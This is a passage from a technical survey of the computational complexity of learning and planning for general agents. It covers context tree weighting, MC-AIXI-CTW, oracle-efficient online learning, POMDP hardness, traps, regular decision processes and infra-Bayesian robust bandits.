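The root's value is ½ × 5/1024 + ½ × 5/16 × 5/16 = 105/2048. Taking the weighted sum over the five trees one by one gives the same answer. The lone root has prior weight 1/2 and assigns the data probability 5/1024, while the other four trees each have weight 1/8 and assign it probability 25/256.

To predict the next bit, the algorithm repeats the calculation with a 0 added, which gives 90/2048, and divides by the old value. The probability of another 0 is 90/105, or 6/7. The lone root, a single coin with no memory, gives 1/2, and the trees that split on the last bit give 7/8. The mixture is already close to 7/8 because the lone root's share of the weight has fallen from 1/2 to 1/21.

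Each new bit affects only the D + 1 nodes whose contexts match the recent past, one per level, whereas averaging over the trees directly would take about 2^(2^D) steps. The loss in prediction quality is also small. Over 10,000 bits of data, the mixture loses at most about 34 bits compared with a tree of four leaves and the best probabilities for it. At most 7 of those bits come from not knowing the tree, and the rest come from not knowing the probabilities. The bound in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* holds for sequences of every length and achieves a lower bound that Rissanen proved in 1984.

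### An approximate AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses this mixture in an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. The agent replaces AIXI's average over all programs with an average over context trees, and AIXI's exhaustive planning with a search that samples possible futures. The paper adapts the trees to an agent by including actions in the context without trying to predict them. It also gives each bit of an observation or reward its own context tree, so that the agent can learn different patterns for different parts of what it sees.

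The agent started without the rules and played nine games: two small mazes, a 4 × 4 grid, two versions of a puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card form of poker, and a version of Pacman with restricted vision. It matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learning agents in every game where Veness and colleagues compared them. In the eight smaller games, it came close to optimal play using 0.1 to 13 seconds of search per move on a 2010-era workstation.

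But the agent learned slowly. It needed 2,500 rounds to play near-optimally in one maze, 500,000 in tic-tac-toe and 5 million in three-card poker. Pacman, with about 10^60 underlying states, was much harder. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its trees used a context of 96 bits, and one round of Pacman took 26 bits to encode, so its predictions could depend on fewer than four rounds of history.

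Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will do poorly in any environment that a tree of bounded depth cannot predict well, and that a large tree needs a prohibitive amount of experience. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio.

One problem is that a context tree can be enormous even when the pattern is simple. Suppose each bit equals the one 20 places earlier nine times out of ten. A program for this rule fits on one line, but a context tree can reach the twentieth bit back only by splitting on the 19 bits in between. It therefore needs 2^20 leaves, about a million, which puts its prior weight below 2^(−1,000,000). It also has to learn the same probabilities separately at each leaf.

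As one remedy, Veness and colleagues propose splitting on chosen yes-or-no questions about the history instead of on the most recent bits. The recursion still works, and if the first question is whether the bit 20 places back was a 1, two leaves are enough. But the designer has to know in advance which questions are worth asking.

This mixture meets part of the specification for a frugal universal prior. It favours simple hypotheses, and the agent can update it quickly and exactly. Its main shortcoming is that it isn't rich enough to describe the real world.

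### Arbitrary experts and an optimization oracle

Context trees have a lot of structure, which raises the question of how much a learner can do without any. In practice, machine learning usually searches for a single hypothesis that fits the data well and rarely averages over many. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) models this search as an optimization oracle. Given any weighted list of past rounds, the oracle returns the expert that would have done best on them, and each call counts as one step.

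They measured the total computing time a learner needs to bring its average regret below a small constant. Without the oracle, the learner needs about N steps. They found an algorithm that uses the oracle to do it in about √N steps, and proved that no algorithm with the oracle can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors when the experts are arbitrary. For N = 2^100, the oracle reduces the time from about 10^30 steps to about 10^15, but the time is still exponential in the length of an expert's description. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner with the same oracle needs only about log N steps.

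This lower bound applies to learners that can access the experts only through the oracle and by looking up individual losses. It might not hold for a learner that could inspect the experts' descriptions. But Hazan and Koren cite a 1990 result by Avrim Blum that gives similar evidence for an explicit class. Under cryptographic assumptions, the class is learnable in polynomial time from independent examples but not from examples that arrive in an arbitrary order.

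*Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) shows that the difficulty depends mostly on where the data come from. Its learner must choose between two predictions after seeing a context, such as a description of a patient. The contexts are independent draws from an unknown distribution, but an adversary chooses the losses. In each round, the algorithm adds random noise to its record of past losses, calls the oracle once to find the best hypothesis for the noisy record, and follows that hypothesis. The regret is of order √(T log N), up to logarithmic factors in T, so the algorithm nearly matches Hedge without listing the hypotheses.

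It works because hypotheses that have done almost equally well on past contexts mostly agree about a new context from the same distribution. But an adversary who also controls the contexts can keep choosing ones where the leading hypotheses disagree.

An agent can't usually rely on independent contexts, because its actions affect what it sees next. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption. The environment can pick a new distribution in each round based on everything that has happened so far, but no context can be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. Under this assumption, a similar algorithm that also makes one oracle call per round has regret of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of contexts that the hypotheses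 can label in every possible way. The learner doesn't need to know σ or the fixed distribution. But if the environment presents a different predetermined context in every round, σ can be at most 1/T, so the bound is at least T and guarantees nothing. *Small Loss Bounds for Online Learning Separated Function Classes* (2025) restricts the hypotheses instead of the data.

Other assumptions help less than one might expect. In *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning*, Wu (2026) gives the learner all T contexts in advance and guarantees that one of the N hypotheses is always right. With unlimited computation, a learner can follow the majority of the hypotheses still consistent with the data and make at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Wu proves that a learner limited to polynomially many oracle calls must make on the order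 of √(T log N) mistakes on some classes. With T = 1,000,000 and log₂ N = 1,000, that is about 32,000 mistakes, ignoring the constant factor, compared with at most 1,000 for the learner with unlimited computation.

In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) let an adversary choose both contexts and labels. Their algorithm runs Hedge over a pool of possible label histories and uses an even weaker oracle to discard those that no hypothesis could have produced. This reduces the number of oracle calls to about T^(d+1), from a previous bound whose exponent could be exponential in the complexity of the class. The number is polynomial in T when d is fixed, but it is about 10^33 for T = 1,000 and d = 10.

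All of these results also assume that the oracle is available. If the hypotheses are short, fast programs, an oracle that always found the best one could solve the search problem from the previous section, which has no efficient solution if one-way functions exist.

### Why the tree mixture factors

Context tree weighting needs no oracle because of the distributive law. There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5. One is a lone root, and each of the others has one of 677 possible subtrees on the left and one of 677 on the right. The sum over these 458,329 pairs equals the sum over the left subtrees times the sum over the right subtrees, so a single multiplication computes it. The same step works at every level below.

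It works because the probability that a tree assigns to the data is a product with one factor per leaf. Each factor depends only on the bits that reach that leaf and is the same in every tree that contains the leaf, so the algorithm can compute it once. The prior is a product too, since the decisions on the left don't affect those on the right. If the prior instead required both halves of the tree to have the same shape, there would be far fewer trees, but the sum would run over 677 matched pairs and would no longer equal the product of two separate sums.

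Some priors other than the original coin flips also factor. In *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors*, Paulichen and Freguglia (2026) let the user choose a weight for every possible leaf and make a tree's prior probability proportional to the product of its leaves' weights. The user can then favour shallow trees or forbid particular contexts, and a version of the recursion still computes the mixture exactly. *Context-tree weighting for real-valued time series* (2021) extends exact averaging to sequences of real numbers. For priors that don't factor, Paulichen and Freguglia report that statisticians use random sampling instead of an exact recursion. Even modestly richer model classes can require much more computation. Veness and colleagues mention three larger classes, proposed by Willems and colleagues in 1996, for which prediction takes time exponential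 in the depth.

General programs don't factor this way. The effect of one instruction usually depends on the rest of the program, and the data don't divide into separate portions for separate instructions. A context tree does divide the data among its leaves, but because the leaves are independent, data at one of the million leaves in the copying example can't improve predictions at the others. A richer prior would have to let parts of a hypothesis share information while still allowing an algorithm to evaluate each part only once.

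## Planning and learning with hidden states and irreversible actions

Context trees make prediction fast, but an agent also has to choose actions. Even an agent that knows the rules of its world perfectly may be unable to plan in polynomial time if it cannot see the whole state. An agent that doesn't know the rules may also make mistakes it cannot undo while learning them.

### Small worlds without traps

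Planning in an MDP with few states is easy. The standard method, dynamic programming, starts at the last round and records the best reward available in each state. It then works backward one round at a time, picking the action in each state that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. With S states, A actions and H rounds, this takes about S² × A × H steps, or a billion for 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 rounds. But when a short description specifies exponentially many states, the best policy may take exponential space to write down, according to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*.

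Learning is also feasible in small worlds without traps. Kosoy's post *Computational complexity of RL with traps* gives posterior sampling as an example. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates on what happened, and draws again. If the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs without traps, this takes polynomial time. In the long run, the agent does as well as the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior.

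Kolter and Ng, in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, note that the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable in all but very restricted cases, and prove that a simple algorithm comes close to it after polynomially many steps. This guarantee allows any behaviour during those steps, so it is of little use when an early action can do irreversible harm. Posterior sampling does especially badly in such environments because the agent eventually samples a hypothesis under which the fatal action looks best. Kosoy concludes that, given enough time, the agent is more or less guaranteed to fall into any trap.

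### Hidden states

In a POMDP, the agent's observations depend on the hidden state but may not identify it. In the tiger puzzle that MC-AIXI-CTW played, the tiger's position is hidden and listening gives a clue. Suppose the clue is right 85% of the time. An agent that starts out thinking left and right equally likely, then hears the tiger on the left, should think it 85% likely to be there, and 97% likely if it hears the same thing again. The agent's probability distribution over hidden states is called its belief state. It contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so a POMDP amounts to an MDP whose states are beliefs.

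There are infinitely many beliefs. With 100 hidden states, even if every probability must be a whole percentage, there are about 5 × 10^58 possible beliefs. The agent could plan over histories of actions and observations instead, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Researchers call these obstacles the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over a limited number of rounds is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent probably could not carry out an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory during play.

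Finding a policy that is only close to optimal is generally no easier. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that getting within a constant error of the best value is PSPACE-hard when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reaches similar conclusions about guaranteeing a constant fraction of the best value. With infinitely many rounds and later rewards counting for less, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy of a given value exists.

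Extra information can also make planning harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that sees its current state and, before acting, exactly where every possible sequence of ℓ actions would take it, roughly like a driver with perfect traffic forecasts. Optimal planning takes polynomial time when ℓ is 1 but is NP-hard when ℓ is 2 or more. The agent could ignore the forecasts and plan as usual, but it would lose the extra reward they make possible.

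### A game made from a logical formula

A short reduction shows where some of this hardness comes from. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each clause has three parts, and an assignment of true or false to every variable satisfies the clause if at least one part holds. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is a standard NP-hard problem. Any such formula can serve as the rules of a game:

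1. A referee picks one of the m clauses at random and keeps it secret.
2. The agent sets the n variables one at a time. It gets no feedback and cannot change a variable once it has set it.
3. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its assignment satisfies the secret clause, and 0 otherwise.

The expected reward is the fraction of clauses that the agent's assignment satisfies. If the formula contains all eight possible clauses on x, y and z, every assignment fails exactly one of them. For example, setting all three variables to true fails only the clause "x is false, or y is false, or z is false". The best expected reward is therefore 7/8, whereas an agent that knew the secret clause could always get 1.

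This is a POMDP whose rules the agent knows completely. The hidden state consists of the secret clause, the current round, and whether the agent has satisfied the clause yet. For 400 clauses and 100 variables, that makes 2 × 400 × 101 = 80,800 states, few enough for dynamic programming if the agent could see the state. But it can't, so the best value is 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. An algorithm that found optimal policies in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. General POMDPs also include observations, which make the problem harder still because a plan needs a response to every sequence of them.

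### Traps

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a minimal example of a trap. In one world, a certain first move takes the agent to Heaven, where every later round goes as well as possible, and any other move takes it to Hell, where every later round goes as badly as possible. In another world, the effects are reversed. No policy has low regret in both worlds, so no learner, whatever its computing power, can succeed on a hypothesis class that contains both. The post adds that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

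Bayes-optimality at least gives a definite answer here, the move more likely to lead to Heaven. The formula game shows that finding this answer can be intractable even when the agent sees every state. Each clause becomes a hypothesis about a deterministic world with one state per variable, plus Heaven and Hell. If the agent sets a variable in a way that satisfies the clause, it goes to Heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 per round forever. Otherwise it moves on to the next variable, and after the last one it goes to Hell, where the reward is always 0. The agent notices when it reaches Heaven, but by then it has no decisions left to make, so its policy still amounts to a single assignment. Its long-run average reward is still the fraction of clauses that assignment satisfies. For 400 clauses and 100 variables, the prior consists of 400 deterministic MDPs with 102 visible states each.

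The hardness depends on irreversibility. If the agent returned to the first variable instead of going to Hell, and the secret clause stayed the same, the agent could set every variable to true and, if that failed, set every variable to false. One of the two must work, because every clause can be satisfied either by making one of its variables true or by making one false.

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour is NP-hard when there may be traps, "even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses". "Small" has to mean polynomial here, as it does when Kosoy applies the word to states a few lines earlier, because the problem is easy for a fixed number of hypotheses. Each observation eliminates the deterministic hypotheses that predicted something else, so with ten hypotheses there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 sets of survivors. Dynamic programming over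 pairs of a visible state and a set of survivors then finds the best policy. With 400 hypotheses, there can be 2^400 such sets, which is too many for this method.

If no assignment satisfies all m clauses, the best value in the game is at most 1 − 1/m, so the reduction shows only that approximating the best value with an error smaller than 1/m is NP-hard. Kosoy's post gives a bound of the same order, one over the number of hypotheses. Kosoy had asked the question on a website for theoretical computer scientists, where a reply mostly settled it.

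### Sensors that reveal enough

Golowich and colleagues noticed that in hard instances like the formula game, the agent gets no observations about the hidden state. They asked whether planning becomes easier when every observation is at least somewhat informative. Measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

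distance between the observations expected under b and b′ ≥ γ × distance between b and b′.

For example, a noisy sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The condition does not restrict how the world moves from state to state. That makes it attractive, because a designer can often add better sensors but can seldom change the dynamics.

Golowich and colleagues proved that approximate planning under this assumption takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n). For n = 100, this is about 10^13, far more than n² but far less than 2^n. Observability helps because an agent that forgets the distant past can soon recover an accurate belief. Suppose one agent knows the true probability of each state, while another has forgotten everything and considers all S states equally likely. If both then see the same observations and update by Bayes' rule,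 the expected distance between their beliefs after t steps is at most S × (1 − γ⁴)^t. A planner therefore needs to remember only recent steps, and the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

The bound is still far from practical. For ten states and γ = 1/2, it guarantees a distance below 0.01 only after 108 steps. With ten observations and two actions, there are about 10^140 different histories of that length. Actual forgetting may be much faster than the bound guarantees. Golowich and colleagues also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for observable POMDPs if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

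γ can be zero even when the sensors distinguish every pair of states. Suppose state 1 produces the letter a or b with equal probability, state 2 produces c or d, state 3 produces a or c, and state 4 produces b or d. Any two states have clearly different letter distributions. But an agent that is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2 expects all four letters with equal probability, and so does one that is equally likely to be in state 3 or 4. A single letter can't distinguish these two beliefs, so γ is zero. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning with sensors that only distinguish pairs of states can take exponential time, again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

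The four-letter example is tractable for another reason, which Dobson, Jog and Shiu identified in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (November 2026). They call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. Each letter in the example could have come from only two states, so guessing between them at random gives ρ = 1/2. Dobson and colleagues proved that approximate planning takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ. Every observable POMDP is decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ², but some decodable POMDPs are not observable.

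The proof works even if old observations keep affecting the agent's belief. If each guess is right with probability 0.1, at least one of the last 66 guesses is right with probability 99.9%. An agent that knew which guess was the latest correct one could discard everything before it and compute its exact belief from there. The agent doesn't know this, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible time, along with the recent history. Once the probabilities are rounded, this summary has few enough possible values for dynamic programming to run in quasi-polynomial time. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

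Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi extended their planning result the same year to agents that don't know the rules. Earlier learning algorithms for POMDPs either made strong assumptions about the dynamics or relied on an oracle for a hard planning problem. The algorithm in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) does neither and runs in quasi-polynomial time. It explores by building a policy cover, a collection of policies that together reach the parts of the state space that matter, rather than by the usual approach of acting on the most optimistic hypothesis.

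The main limitation of these results for a frugal universal prior is the number of possible observations they need. Observability requires at least as many possible observations as states. Decodability relaxes this only slightly, since guessing right with probability ρ in every one of S states takes at least ρS possible observations. The running times grow with the numbers of states and possible observations, so neither condition helps with a world of 2^100 states.

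### Regular decision processes

Hidden states are also manageable when the agent can work them out from its history. In a regular decision process, the next observation and reward can depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite automaton that changes state deterministically after each observation. An agent that knows the automaton always knows the automaton's current state, so planning reduces to planning in an ordinary MDP. Kosoy proposed the same model as a "unifilar MDP" before learning that it already had a name.

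*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) showed how to learn such a world. In its running example, an agent crosses a grid of two rows and m columns, with an enemy in one of the two cells of each column. Each enemy has its own probability of being in the upper cell, and whenever the agent hits an enemy, all of them switch to a second set of probabilities. The automaton needs only 2m states to record the column and which set is in use.

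Their agent acts at random, restarting from time to time, and groups together histories that seem to lead to the same future. The groups become the states of an automaton. The agent then solves the corresponding MDP and repeats the process with more data. The time this takes is polynomial in the number of automaton states, the number of actions, the size of the rewards, how far ahead the agent looks, and three less familiar quantities:

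| Quantity | Meaning | Learning is slow when |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The lowest probability that random actions reach a given state within n steps, where n is the number of automaton states | Some state requires a precise sequence of actions |
| Distinguishability | How much the probability of some future sequence differs between two states, under random actions | Two different states look almost alike |
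| Degree of determinism | The lowest nonzero probability of any observation | Some possible events are very rare |

Ronca and De Giacomo prove that all of these parameters are necessary for any algorithm if noisy parity functions are hard to learn. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of a chosen set of input bits are 1. The set is easy to find from clean examples, but no efficient method is known when noise flips some of the answers. An automaton can compute the parity of n bits with about 2n states by tracking its position and whether the count so far is odd. Two states that differ only in whether the count is odd produce the same future except in how the final answer relates to all the remaining bits. Each pattern of those bits is exponentially rare, so the automaton's distinguishability is exponentially low even though it has few states.

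*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) improves on earlier methods for learning regular decision processes from a fixed dataset. One of its techniques needs fewer samples when the environment's patterns are simple in the sense of formal language theory, and another needs less memory for long planning horizons.

### Passwords

Kosoy's password game, in which an agent must find a hidden n-bit code by typing it into a terminal, is a regular decision process with very low reachability. The automaton only has to record how many digits the agent has typed and whether they have all been right, which takes 2n + 1 states, or 81 for a 40-bit password. The game has no traps, and planning is trivial for an agent that knows the password. But random typing succeeds with probability 2^(−40) per attempt, and a systematic search takes about 550 billion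 attempts on average.

The missing feedback causes all of the difficulty. If the terminal showed after each digit whether it was right, the agent would need at most one failed attempt per digit, or 40 in all.

A short description is not enough to guarantee low regret, though it had seemed a promising basis for a regret bound. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a result by Russo and Van Roy for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, a measure of how much the agent has to learn. This result does not extend by analogy to guessing a password. A 40-bit password contains only 40 bits of information, but learning it can take a huge number of attempts because each wrong one eliminates just one password out of about a trillion.

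Ronca and De Giacomo avoid such games by letting their time bound grow as reachability falls. In effect, they assume that an agent acting at random will reach every state reasonably often. Kosoy considers this a good starting point but clearly not general enough. Much of what people do, such as cooking a meal, would almost never happen by chance.

### Exploration and prediction

The password game is hard because the agent lacks information, but exploration can also be computationally hard even when a modest amount of data would be enough. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, proved this for block MDPs, which model an agent with rich observations, such as camera images, in a world with few underlying states. Each observation determines the hidden state through a decoding function. The agent doesn't know this function, only that it belongs to some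 class, such as all neural networks of a certain size.

The corresponding prediction problem is regression, in which a learner sees labeled observations, with labels that depend only on the hidden state, and must predict the labels of new observations. Theorists already knew that finding a good policy in a block MDP is at least as hard as regression. Golowich and colleagues asked whether it is harder, and a simplified two-step version of their construction shows why it can be harder.

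The hidden state is a random bit b. The agent sees an observation of the state, chooses whether to flip the state, and then sees an observation of the result. To end in state 0 every time, the agent has to work out b from the first observation. Each observation contains a random string of bits, an encrypted copy of the state, and a noisy bit. The noisy bit is the parity of the string over a secret set of positions, XORed with the state and then flipped with 49% probability. An agent that discovered the secret set could decrypt the state.

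A learner with labels has an advantage here. Suppose each label matches b three times out of four. Adding the label to the noisy bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, cancels b and leaves a parity with a flip rate of 49.5%. The exploring agent has no labels, and it can apparently do no better than add the noisy bits from its two observations and correct for its own action. This also cancels b, but both bits are very noisy, so the flip rate of their sum is 49.98%. Distinguishing a coin with the first flip rate from a fair coin takes on the order of 40,000 tosses, compared with about 25 million for the second.

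Random actions reach every state in this small game, so the full theorem needs longer episodes. It states that for any constant C, there are block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression, where H is the length of an episode, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states, and |Φ| the number of possible decoding functions. The theorem assumes that the time to learn a parity grows faster than any polynomial as the flip rate approaches 50%. Exploration here involves no reward, and the goal is to find policies that reach every reachable state. Regression is easier only on data that an agent acting in one of these block MDPs could have produced.

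A second theorem covers agents that do seek reward. Under a different cryptographic assumption, there are block MDPs in which an agent with free access to a regression oracle still needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate answers. The oracle doesn't help because every fixed sequence of actions in these MDPs leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the agent can't create informative labels by comparing the results of different actions.

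These theorems complicate Kosoy's suggestion that deep learning may already be a learning algorithm for the frugal universal prior. Most of the evidence for deep learning's power comes from prediction, and a class of worlds that is easy to predict may still be hard to explore. But the hard worlds in the proofs contain deliberate encryption, and Golowich and colleagues list three cases in which reinforcement learning does reduce to regression. Either the agent starts with data that already cover whatever any policy could reach, each episode has only one step, or transitions are deterministic, so fixed sequences of actions are enough to explore.

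### Kosoy's proposals

Kosoy has suggested several ways to deal with traps and passwords besides metacognitive agents, which would run programs to learn about their own planning problems.

One approach is to look for approximation algorithms. For many NP-hard problems, theorists know or conjecture the best approximation achievable in polynomial time, and Kosoy hopes for a similar result about Bayesian planning with traps. Such a result already exists for the formula game. If every clause involves three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee beating 7/8 by any fixed amount, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

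But unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the Bayes-optimal value for every prior. Suppose the agent must win five formula games in a row to reach Heaven, with a new secret clause each time. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the best value is still 1. If no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of it, the best value is at most (7/8)^5, about 0.51, and adding more games brings it arbitrarily close to 0. The number of hypotheses remains polynomial for any fixed number of games.

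A very weak guarantee is easy to get when rewards are never negative. The agent multiplies the probability of each of N hypotheses by the best reward available under it, then follows the best policy for the hypothesis with the highest product. This secures at least 1/N of the Bayes-optimal value. A useful theorem would have to improve on 1/N for priors with some additional structure. Kosoy also asks whether the problem is PSPACE-hard as well as NP-hard. If it is PSPACE-hard, a precise result about approximation would be much less likely.

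Another proposal, the expanding safety envelope, starts from actions that the agent already knows to be safe. For example, a robot might know that the corridors of a building are safe. While exploring them, it learns from signs on the doors which rooms have no stairs. It can then enter those rooms, where it may learn about others. A theorem would compare the robot with the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the robot can discover this way. If entering a room were the only way to learn that it was safe, the robot would never enter, and the comparison would not penalize it for staying out, however valuable the room was.

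This approach needs a safe starting point, and the formula game doesn't have one, since any choice might lead to Hell. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also acknowledges that with a rich prior, an agent can at best discover approximately that an action is safe. Guaranteeing any optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks is likely to be intractable. Kosoy suggests asking for a guarantee only when the agent's beliefs are close to a prior that lets it gradually discover which actions are safe.

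For passwords, Kosoy would change the definition of regret. Suppose the password has 20 bits, each correct entry pays 1, and the agent has 1,000 attempts. Someone who knew the password would earn 1,000. The best possible learner tries a different password each time until it finds the right one, and it expects to earn about 0.48. Its regret is therefore almost 1,000, nearly the same as that of an agent that never tries. If the whole game is instead treated as a single hypothesis, in which the terminal generates a random password, then knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't reveal the password. Nobody can expect to earn more than 0.48, so the best learner has no regret.

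Taken to the extreme, this would treat the entire prior as one random world, and every Bayes-optimal agent would have zero regret by definition, even if it never learned anything. To separate what the agent should learn from what it may treat as noise, Kosoy proposes using sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics. A world can be described as a program plus an input, and its sophistication is the length of the shortest program among the descriptions whose total length is close to the shortest possible. In the password game, the program contains the rules of the terminal and the input contains the password, which has no pattern for a program to exploit. A regret bound could then treat the two parts differently, requiring the agent to learn the rules quickly even though it would still have to work through the passwords.

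## Robust linear bandits: an infra-Bayesian learner that runs in polynomial time

In a bandit problem, the agent chooses among the same options, called arms, in every round, and there are no hidden states or traps. This makes bandits a good setting for testing whether credal sets alone make planning and learning intractable.

In a robust bandit, the learner knows the set of arms X, the set of possible outcomes D, a reward function r(x, y) and a hypothesis class. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. One hypothesis h is true, but the learner doesn't know which. Each round goes as follows:

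1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary, who has seen x and everything that happened before, picks any distribution in the credal set h(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

An arm's value is the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows, and regret compares the learner's reward with V, the value of the best arm.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced this model, with the example of a city that chooses new traffic light timings each day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is steady, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The arms are the light timings, the outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward falls as drivers spend longer at red lights. A hypothesis fixes the average total,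 and the adversary chooses the split.

Older bandit models don't fit this problem. A stochastic bandit needs a fixed reward distribution for each arm, which the changing split rules out. An adversarial linear bandit lets conditions change daily, but each day's reward must be a linear function of the arm. It might not be, because drivers could switch destinations abruptly when a light gets slightly longer. The robust bandit allows both daily changes and abrupt switches, but the learner competes only with the best worst-case value, not with the arm that would have done best in hindsight.

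### Low regret without a fast algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses. It picks the most optimistic one and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough, then discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly. The learner does well if the optimistic hypothesis is right and soon detects the error if it is wrong. Kosoy proved that the regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when each hypothesis constrains the average outcome by linear equations.

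The restriction to equations matters because, for a family of inequalities in D dimensions, Kosoy's lower bound on regret is of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.95 when D is 41. But the restriction excludes some natural hypotheses. If the outcome is a single number, such as a price, a linear equation either fixes its average exactly or doesn't constrain it at all, so the earlier hypothesis that a rival's average price stays between 9 and 11 doesn't fit directly.

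Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much broader class of problems, including episodic reinforcement learning, where each "arm" is a whole policy. Their learner chooses arms at random, with probabilities that balance reward against information. If these choices would do badly under some hypothesis, the outcomes should soon expose that hypothesis. They define the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how well a learner can strike this balance. If the coefficient shrinks quickly enough as the learner's estimates improve, and good estimates are available, the learner can achieve regret of order T^p for some p below 1.

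The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts lie far from its credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning forever and the forecasts must approach the true credal set. An extra, pessimistic bettor makes money when the market overestimates rewards. Without it, a forecast could stay consistent with the true hypothesis forever and still be too high. For example, if the true hypothesis is only that an arm yields an average reward of at least 0.7, and the arm actually yields 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never conflicts with the hypothesis.

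Like Hedge, this market needs little data but a lot of computation. Its total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but it updates every bettor's wealth after every round. For infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy place bettors on a finite grid of hypotheses. With ten dimensions, a resolution of 0.1 and the other parameters set to 1, their bound on the grid's size is about 10^39.

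The regret bounds are better than earlier ones. For linear robust bandits, the dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class improves from Z² to Z. For robust MDPs, in which the adversary picks each transition from a credal set, regret grows as √T instead of T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T for robust MDPs. Such an algorithm is known for a related two-player game, but it requires the learner to see the opponent's actions.

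### Balls and linear equations

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case of the linear problem that has an efficient learner. The arms fill a Euclidean ball in any number of dimensions, and so do the outcomes. The reward is linear, r(x, y) = a·x + b·y. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome,

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

and the adversary can pick any distribution over outcomes whose average satisfies them. The learner doesn't know C, B or d.

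In a small example, an arm is a number x between −1 and 1. An outcome is a point (u, s) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is s. Suppose the true equation is u = 0.3 + 0.5x. The equation doesn't constrain s, so the adversary chooses the lowest value the disc allows, −√(1 − u²).

| Arm x | Average u | Worst average reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.98 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.84 |
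| 1 | 0.8 | −0.60 |

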